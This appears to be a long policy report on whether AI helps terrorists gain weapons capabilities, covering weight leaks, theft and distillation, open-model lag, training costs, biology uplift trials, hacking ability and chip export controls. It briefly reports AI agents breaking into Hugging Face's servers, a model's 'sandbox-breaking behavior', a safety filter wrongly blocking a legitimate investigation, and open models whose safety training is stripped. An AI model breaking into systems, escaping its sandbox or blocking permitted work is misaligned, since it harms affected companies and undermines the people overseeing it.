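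Yet Warren did not think the article would let anybody build the weapon. He said that building one would take a large, advanced industry and a team of resourceful scientists, and that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". He feared that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends and build one sooner. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, by his count 26 years after the first American test, so he did not believe that the knowledge was as easy to find as the magazine claimed.

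The injunction kept the article out of print for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* describes how it ended. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator, pointing out where the supposed secrets had already appeared. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, his answer was classified, so the defendants could not read it. Then a private citizen, Charles Hansen, described the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also printed. The government dropped the case, an appeals court cancelled the injunction, and Morland's article came out in November.

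The attempt to keep the information secret failed, and the court case brought the article far more attention than it would otherwise have had. But 47 years later no terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon of any kind, because anyone who read the article still needed the material and the industry to make one. Publishing the weights of an AI model is different, because the file is the finished product.

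Lawyers have begun to ask whether the 1954 Act applies to AI. *AI "Born Secret"?* (Zhang and Henderson) argues that a model that explained how to build a bomb might be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had pieced the answer together from public sources. If users can retrieve such information from an open-weight model, the weights might be secret from the moment of training. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Once weights are public, the company can't recall them or filter the answers people get from them.

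Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that courts would hold a model's developer liable. That seems too confident, because their main precedent is a preliminary order that does not bind other judges and that an appeals court cancelled. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments may do better to intervene later in the process. For nuclear weapons, that would mean guarding fissile material, which governments already do. The Act covers only nuclear technology, so it would not help restrict other dangerous knowledge.

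### Export controls on encryption

Encryption software is a closer precedent for model weights than Morland's article, because the user can run the file and needs no factory. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, a method of encoding messages that became widely used. Sastry and colleagues cite this as an example of how hard algorithms are to govern.

The government nevertheless kept strong encryption under export control. Through most of the 1990s it was on the Munitions List, alongside goods that the list treats as "inherently military in character", according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Programmers could not export encryption hardware, software or related technical information without permission, according to MIT CSAIL's *Export controls*, and posting a program on the internet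 counted as an export if foreigners could reach it. Critics challenged the rules in court, most notably in Bernstein v. US Department of State.

The controls loosened in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton (1996) decided to stop listing commercial encryption as a defence article, citing the market's economic interests among his reasons. The Commerce Department took over the controls that December but kept restrictions. Officials argued that the controls could still work well, because few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption and most of those were friendly. In January 2000 the department issued much looser rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) reported that these seemed to satisfy the industry, though privacy groups still worried about government surveillance.

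The controls may have delayed the spread of good encryption for some years, but they became harder to defend as more ordinary businesses wanted it. Governments did not face that pressure over HEU, because hardly anyone wants to buy it for legitimate purposes. AI is closer to encryption in this respect, since many of the most useful models could also be misused.

Model weights are in one respect easier to keep scarce than encryption was. A good programmer can write a working version of an encryption method from a published description, using an ordinary computer, but reconstructing a leading model's weights from a paper would require paying for the training again. A developer that guards its weights well can therefore keep them scarce until a competitor trains an equally capable model and publishes it.

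## What the record shows about how AI models spread

Many developers give their models' weights away, and someone may steal the weights that others try to keep secret. A developer whose weights stay secret can still lose its monopoly on what its model can do, because a competitor may train another model on the first one's answers or independently reach the same level.

The best-known early case was the leak of LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download, and Meta had no way to recall them. That July, Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

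### Publication and theft

Most of the spread since then has been deliberate. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, its most powerful open model. People who download such a model can remove its safety training, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested Kimi K3 on hacking tasks, and according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. Anthropic, which does not publish the weights of its Claude models, was able to identify and ban accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

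Companies have commercial reasons to publish model weights. Open models tend to be cheaper, and customers can adapt them and keep their data private. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged the risks but argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. A developer cannot recall weights it has already published, but it can withhold those of later models. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but offers Qwen3-Max only through its own service.

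Theft is harder to document. In October 2026 intruders twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs and customises models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a well-known criminal group carried out the first attack for money and that the second came through an outside cloud provider. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's notice, states that the intruders reached billing records, datasets and unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, also mentions partially created models.

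This case is modest because the thieves seem to have wanted credentials they could resell, and a half-trained customer model is not a leading one. But it shows that service companies store valuable weights, as do the laboratories that train the best-known models. As with smuggled uranium, the public hears mainly about thefts that somebody noticed.

Criminals also steal access to AI models without stealing the models themselves. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes underground sellers who offer access to Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models at discounts of up to 97%. The companies look for such accounts and close them, although some sellers promise a free replacement. Stolen access is therefore a weaker kind of spread than a stolen model file, which keeps working whatever the developer does.

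### Imitation and rediscovery

A developer can copy much of what a model does without seeing its weights. The developer sends the model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to answer the same way. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for 3% of the computing power, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

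In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, the agencies also said that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable to train Kimi K3.

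The agencies work for one side in a trade rivalry, and an outsider can't easily check how much of any Chinese model's ability came from American models. The practice also occurs outside China. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. If the account of Kimi K3 is right, Moonshot imitated a capability that Anthropic offered only as a monitored service, then made it available to the public by publishing the result.

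Distillation has limits. The imitator still needs a capable model of its own to start from and enough chips to train it, and it cannot begin until the teacher model is available. Distillation also works better for catching up with the teacher than for overtaking it. Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models at developing software exploits, and The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain why.

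The clearest recent case of independent rediscovery also concerns hacking. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found unusually large jumps in the hacking ability of two models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic allowed only participants in a programme called Project Glasswing to use Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to end. AISI inferred that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

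There is no sign that OpenAI needed anything from Anthropic to build a model about as capable as Mythos. The two companies read the same published research and scale up similar methods, so it's not surprising that they reached this level at about the same time. Anthropic's caution may have kept Mythos itself away from criminals, but it could not stop other companies from building similar models. Terrorist groups can't afford to develop such a model themselves, but one of the companies that does may publish its weights.

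### How far open models trail closed ones

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind closed models, according to Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. For each day in that period, they found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better than the best open model, and counted the months since then. They compared models using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number.

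The size of the lag depends heavily on what counts as "clearly better". The index scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They used a generous rule, treating an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

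For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. By the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind when it came out, and the lag kept growing until someone published a better open model.

The average gap in score was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four-month figure therefore looks short, though part of the difference comes from the generous rule.

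AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured the lag on hacking alone for two Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

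The institute also tested the models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking when it was released, so AISI's overall range of four to seven months understates how far behind V4-Pro was on this test. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, and they contain no defenders trying to stop the attack.

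It is not clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. By Epoch AI's measure it has grown slightly, from an average of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, but by AISI's it has shrunk, from six to ten months through most of 2025. Each estimate depends on a handful of leading models, so a single release can move it by a month or two.

The gap varies with the test, even for one model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on a different index of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that open models trailed by about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

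The shorter figures are probably too short. Developers can see public benchmarks and may train their models to do well on them, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's figure to nearly eight months. Some of the gap on private tests may arise because testers use outside companies to run the open models, and those companies may not run them at full quality. The best closed laboratories also hold back some of their strongest models, so outsiders can't test them or count them as part of the frontier. AISI, on the other hand, may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

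Benchmark averages can also mislead, because an open model that is a few months behind on average may be years behind, or not behind at all, on the one skill that a group lacks. AISI warns against using its hacking results to draw conclusions about any other capability. Only trials with people can show whether a model with a high score can make up for a person's lack of practical skill.

Even if the true lag is eight months or a year, it is much shorter than the four years the Soviet Union needed to copy the American bomb, and the Soviet Union did not then make the bomb available to everyone. AISI values the lag in AI because it gives defenders time to use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses. AISI also says its results do not predict whether open models will match the jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

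### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Even if companies stopped publishing strong models, a group could train its own once the computing power needed for a given level of performance had fallen far enough. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scored higher on the index and took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many.

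Suppose that a capability costs $100 million to train today and that a group has $1 million. If the cost falls by a factor of *f* every year, then after *t* years it will be $100 million ÷ *f*ᵗ. The group can afford it when *f*ᵗ reaches 100, which happens after

t = ln(100) ÷ ln(f) years

The wait is 4.2 years at *f* = 3, 2.6 years at *f* = 6, and 1.1 years at *f* = 60. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of *f*, estimates of the rate that differ twentyfold give waits that differ by less than a factor of four.

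All three rates come from published estimates. The lowest is from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. The middle one is from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The highest is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which examines models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each level of ability, it takes the models that reached that level with the least computing power so far and measures how fast that minimum fell. Weighting the levels by the author's judgement gave 60× per year, while taking the median gave 16×. The author expected 20× for the following year, and at least one commenter on the full version of the post thought the estimate too high.

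| Estimate | Yearly factor | Wait | Stated range of the factor | Wait across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | 3 | 4.2 years | 1.5 to 64 | 11.4 to 1.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.6 years | 1 to 50 | never to 1.2 years |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10 | 2.0 years | 2 to 50 | 6.6 to 1.2 years |
| MIRI, expectation | 20 | 1.5 years | 2 to 200 | 6.6 to 0.9 years |
| MIRI, highest estimate | 60 | 1.1 years | none given | |

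The ranges are so wide because nobody can measure the quality of training methods directly. Ho and colleagues use a simple equation,

C = k × ln(F) + b

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the computing power used to train it, *k* is how much extra computing power helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by 0.297 in a year and *k* is 0.168, as they estimate, the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of

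exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Only three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, had enough data to estimate *k*. The second generation alone gives a yearly factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. In the example, the wait would be 3.3 years with a factor of 4 and 1.5 years with a factor of 20.

A million dollars may also buy less than the formula implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In its experiments, replacing an older kind of network with a modern one cut the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 at a very small scale and by a factor of 26 at a scale thirty times larger. Two changes whose benefits grow with scale in this way account for most of the gains it estimates up to 2023. If this is right, much of the measured progress came from companies spending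 more, and a group with a small budget would not get all of it. The conclusion is tentative, though, because the largest experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the training runs to which the paper extends its results.

Some of the saving also depends on other developers' spending. When a developer trains a model on a stronger one's answers, analysts usually leave the stronger model's cost out of the total. The American agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models to train V3, so V3's small training run may have depended partly on another developer's large one. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million for this reason. Epoch AI says that better data in general probably explains much of the progress, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend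 billions of dollars on data.

The formula also leaves out salaries, failed runs and the knowledge of how to train a model well. It assumes that the group learns the newest methods as soon as anybody has them, although leading companies keep many of theirs secret. It also ignores any fall in the price of chips, which would shorten the waits. The waits in the table are therefore a rough guide to when a small company with good engineers could reach today's level, and a terrorist group would probably take longer.

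If the lags that Epoch AI and AISI measured hold, a terrorist group would wait only months for someone else to publish a good enough model, and would spend nothing on training. Falling training costs matter mainly because they let more organisations publish such a model, and only one has to do so.

### What strong models still cost

It has not become cheap to have the best model. The computing power used to train notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, according to an estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Had that pace continued for the 2.6 years it takes the group in the example to afford today's capability at *f* = 6, the leading developers would by then be using about

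4.1^2.57 ≈ 38

times as much computing power as today, with the improved methods as well. The pace may have slowed. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5, released in 2025, is only about three times its figure for GPT-4, though its equally rough estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is about 24 times.

A group with an old model would thus face defenders with much better ones, but that helps only if the defenders can use them. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the safety restrictions on Claude models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked part of it, so the company used open-weight models instead. And for some purposes, a group's model doesn't need to be better than anyone else's. A model that is good enough to help with a dangerous step today will still be good enough in three years, unless someone has made the step harder.

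Running a model costs far less than training one. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies, so its real costs may have differed. Still, almost any group could afford a few dollars for an attempt.

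The low prices are for using someone else's data centre, whose owner can refuse service even when the weights are public. To avoid depending on that owner, the group has to own or steal the hardware, and a strong model may need dozens of chips. Some criminals and state-backed hackers break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there, LB.ua reports. According to Google's threat researchers, one such group was a Chinese espionage team. These intrusions have cost some victims more than $100,000 in a single day, according to 杨, so they are easy to notice once the bill arrives. They suggest that computing power is still scarce enough to be worth stealing, although thieves also steal things they could have bought.

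The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability is falling too. In June 2024 Google published Gemma 2 9B, a model small enough to run on one good graphics card. It scored 119.5 on Epoch AI's index, against 121.8 for the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released a year earlier, a difference within the margin of error. An index of benchmarks may overstate a small model's ability, and GPT-4 was no longer the best model by then. But anyone who downloaded Gemma could run it at home, and no company could see what they asked it.

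## Trials of whether AI supplies missing skill

A private copy of a language model helps a terrorist group only if it enables members to do something they could not do before. Researchers call this gain *uplift* and define it as the increase in a person's chance of completing a task with an AI tool, compared with a stated baseline such as internet search. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a bomb, so most of the public evidence comes from biology, where they can set safe tasks that need some of the same skills as dangerous ones.

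### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, they spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working on tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and the leading language models of the time, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

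The participants received lessons only in safety and in using language models. Each task stated only a goal, so they had to find a method and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

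Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without. One of the trial's organisers writes in a post for the testing organisation METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk. The team had registered its main measure in advance, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

But so few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If two more people with models had succeeded and two fewer without, the counts would have been six and three, and the models would have appeared to double the success rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the group that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs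 from 0.24 to 2.62. The team calculated that if the models really doubled the odds of finishing (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), a trial of this size would detect the difference only about 36% of the time.

The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, which also included measuring RNA and small volumes of liquid. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The pooled results suggest that a person with language models was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a person without them, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a slightly lower chance of success to more than double the chance, but probably not triple.

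Small gains at each task could add up over a long project. If a person needed to complete three independent tasks and a model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of

1.42³ ≈ 2.9

The trial gives little sign of this. The same pooled analysis estimates a factor of 1.32 for the core sequence, again with an interval that includes no effect.

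The clearest benefit was in growing cells. About 69% of people with AI models managed it, compared with 55% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further on average through the other tasks, even when they did not finish.

The 55% of novices who grew cells with a search engine and videos may be the more important number. Growing cells depends on clean technique and on judging their health by eye, which people usually learn from a mentor, and the researchers had expected novices to find it hard. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. The novices' success fits poorly with Danzig's view that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists failed because they lacked a hands-on feel for the work, although keeping cells alive in a well-equipped laboratory falls far short of making a weapon.

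The trial also left out much of what a terrorist group would have to do. The participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or hide their work, and they never combined the separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, they had only eight weeks and could not study at home. A patient group with one trained biologist might do much better with the same models.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

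*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives an explanation for low completion rates other than that text can't replace practice. The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on DNA assembly, which only 12 of the 77 people with models completed.

The original analysis had counted 56 of those people as requesting the correct materials, which suggested that most of them then failed at the bench. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong. The notebooks show that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had tried something that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual part of the task changes from

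12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%

to

12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

Choosing the pieces is a computational task that takes no manual skill. The models often chose the wrong ones, and the novices could not tell. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a similar weakness in models, which could find the sequences they needed in online databases but struggled to put them together in the right order.

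The 41% may be an overestimate, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the reanalysis makes it much harder to read the trial as proof of a lasting barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. The researchers expect a new trial to find more uplift, which is plausible, but better advice will not necessarily make novices more successful.

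Their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. They may be right about the route, but experienced people can forget how hard their work is for a beginner, and about 94% of the novices in the trial did not complete even the three core tasks.

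### Much larger gains on paper

Results differ in tests that end with a written answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computing exercises, some of which took up to 13 hours. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

The study's headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this is a ratio of odds. Starting from 5%, it implies odds of

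(0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 4.16 ≈ 0.22

and so a chance of

0.22 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 18%

That is still three to four times as many correct answers. Experts had also attempted four of the question sets without AI, and novices with models beat them on three. In one test of practical virology, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, though, so the comparison may be unfair to them.

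The UK AI Security Institute also found a large effect when it asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with language models as for those with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). As an illustration, if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, about 54% of the other group would have. The institute scored the plans on a ten-point scale and checked that scale by carrying out some of the plans in a laboratory.

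These people had to write a plan that somebody else could carry out. The institute's own laboratory studies test hands-on skill more directly. According to the same report, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no success rates for these studies and no comparison with people who lacked a model. The link with heavier use also doesn't show that the model caused the success, since determined people may both ask more questions and take more care. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success at growing cells.

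### Why the tests disagree

The difference arises partly because answering a question needs only explicit knowledge, which a language model can supply in writing, while a laboratory task also needs the tacit knowledge that weapons programmes often lacked. Even on a written exercise in the study by Zhang and colleagues, models did not help novices who already had the key information. All the novices in that exercise received the scientific article on which the task was based, and those with models scored 53%, slightly below the 58% of those without. An error in the instructions makes this result less reliable than the others, but it is consistent with the idea that models help most by finding and explaining information.

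Users also fail to benefit from much of a model's ability. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model working alone scored 49%, while novices who could consult models scored only 25%. The novices sometimes overruled correct advice. In the laboratory trial, participants often accepted wrong advice that an expert would have caught. Four in ten never sent a model a photograph of their work, although they could have.

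Standard tests usually leave out the person using the model. Specialists write the questions, use the correct technical terms and include all the relevant details, whereas a novice with a dish of dying cells may not know which details to mention. Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) also found, in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, that many tests have become too easy to be informative. Recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks, which researchers think are most relevant to real dangers.

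A laboratory trial comes closest to what a terrorist group would have to do, so Hong's modest result deserves more weight than a high score on a question set. But the result was out of date when it appeared, because four new leading models had come out while the trial was running. METR reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR's post proposes two such trials a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. According to the post, this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do for a model whose weights it has already published.

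### What Anthropic concludes about its own models

Companies release models without waiting for trials of this kind. Anthropic sorts the danger of chemical and biological weapons into two levels. CB-1 concerns making known weapons, and the higher level, CB-2, concerns new ones. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was treating Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In June it had called the same judgement about Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had good resources.

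The CB-1 judgement is more alarming than the laboratory trial but doesn't contradict it. Anthropic was judging models a year newer than those in the trial, and a company can treat a model as dangerous because it cannot show that the model is safe. That rule is sensible for deciding when to apply safeguards, but it doesn't measure how many more people could make a weapon.

Anthropic gave teams of specialists 16 hours to work on difficult research problems with Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the findings. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders thought people without it would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model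 often misjudged how new an idea was and which technical details mattered.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Thezvi agrees, but complains that the company does not make clear what result would have changed its conclusion. The participants' statements are also weaker evidence than a comparison group, because the participants had to guess how they would have done without the model. Anthropic both sets the thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to the threshold for new weapons.

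Outsiders have checked some of this work. Some of Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, list tests of biological risk with CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. These include the card for Claude Opus 4.5 and one from early 2026. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk for Mythos 5.1, the version before the newest.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the newest model before its release. It mentions them in connection with unsafe behaviour by the model itself, so their involvement is not evidence that anyone outside the company confirmed its conclusions about biology.

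Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI does not help anyone make a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. That could pay for many more laboratory trials, but the lab may have to judge models made by its main funders.

### Nuclear weapons

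Much less is public about nuclear weapons. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, to test its models for nuclear risk. The testing is classified because the testers have to know weapon secrets to tell whether an answer is right. The Claude Opus 4.5 card has less than a page on nuclear and radiological risks and about twelve pages on biology. Outsiders can learn from it that the testing exists, but not what the testers asked the models to do or how much the models helped.

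The biology results are weak evidence about bomb-building. A group building a bomb would have to shape and handle metal it could not easily replace, and there is no particular reason to expect a model that helps people grow cells to help equally with that. If the estimate of 1.42 did apply to bomb-building, a group with enough material in Bunn's example would have a 57% chance of making a working bomb instead of 40%, and the risk of an attack over ten years would rise from 29% to 39%. With the sceptic's inputs, the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.4%. In both cases, the group would still have to get highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a language model cannot supply.

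### Cyber attack, where nothing is scarce

An attack on a computer network requires no rare material. The attacker needs a computer and access to a model, and can repeat most failed steps for a few dollars. The model can type the commands itself, so the attacker does not have to turn its advice into skilled manual work. If AI can make up for missing know-how in any field, it should do so first in cyberattacks.

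AI models have quickly become better at hacking. In late 2023 the best models completed less than 9% of the tasks that the UK AI Security Institute rates as suitable for an apprentice hacker. Two years later they completed about half, and one model had managed some tasks that normally require ten years of experience. But they still did badly at long attacks. In a nine-stage attack on one simulated network, models often completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two.

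By spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could complete a whole simulated attack. A little arithmetic suggests why such a jump can come suddenly. In an attack with 32 steps, like one that the institute uses, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, with no second chances, will complete the whole attack in

0.9³² ≈ 3%

of its attempts. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, the figure is

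0.98³² ≈ 52%

These figures show that a modest improvement in reliability can turn an attack that almost always fails into one that often works. They are not estimates for either model, because real models can retry many steps.

Unlike the simulations, a real company may have defenders who notice an intruder long before the last step. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 succeeded against real servers. The institute also found that improving the software around a model raised its scores by nearly ten percentage points, so a quick test can understate what a determined attacker would get from the same model.

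It may be hard to build a capable general model that lacks hacking skill. Anthropic says it did not train Opus 5 specifically for hacking, and that whatever hacking ability the model has probably comes from being better in general. A company that wanted to sell a good programming assistant that couldn't hack might therefore have to block requests rather than leave something out of the training.

The same ability helps defenders, who can look for weaknesses before an attacker does. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, though some of them may have appeared in its training data. Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser may be stronger evidence. One of its engineers told Help Net Security that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. An organisation that repairs its software this way can make the attacker's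 task harder again, but many hospitals, town councils and small firms run old software that nobody is repairing.

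## Controls on AI chips, model weights and access

Governments and companies can slow the spread of dangerous AI capabilities in several ways. The US government restricts who may buy advanced chips, developers guard the weights of their strongest models, and some developers offer certain abilities only to customers they have vetted. American officials wrote the chip rules with China in mind, so any protection the rules give against terrorists is a by-product.

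### American chip rules

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By autumn 2026, exporters needed a licence to send these chips to about 40 countries, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that the licence requirement also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

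The rules have also loosened in one respect. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell selected Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials thought such sales could slow China's efforts to make its own chips. The terms, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen their customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

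Enforcement has been slow. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). In November 2026 the treasury secretary said Commerce had been late to act. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) mentions reports that the department had ignored smuggling.

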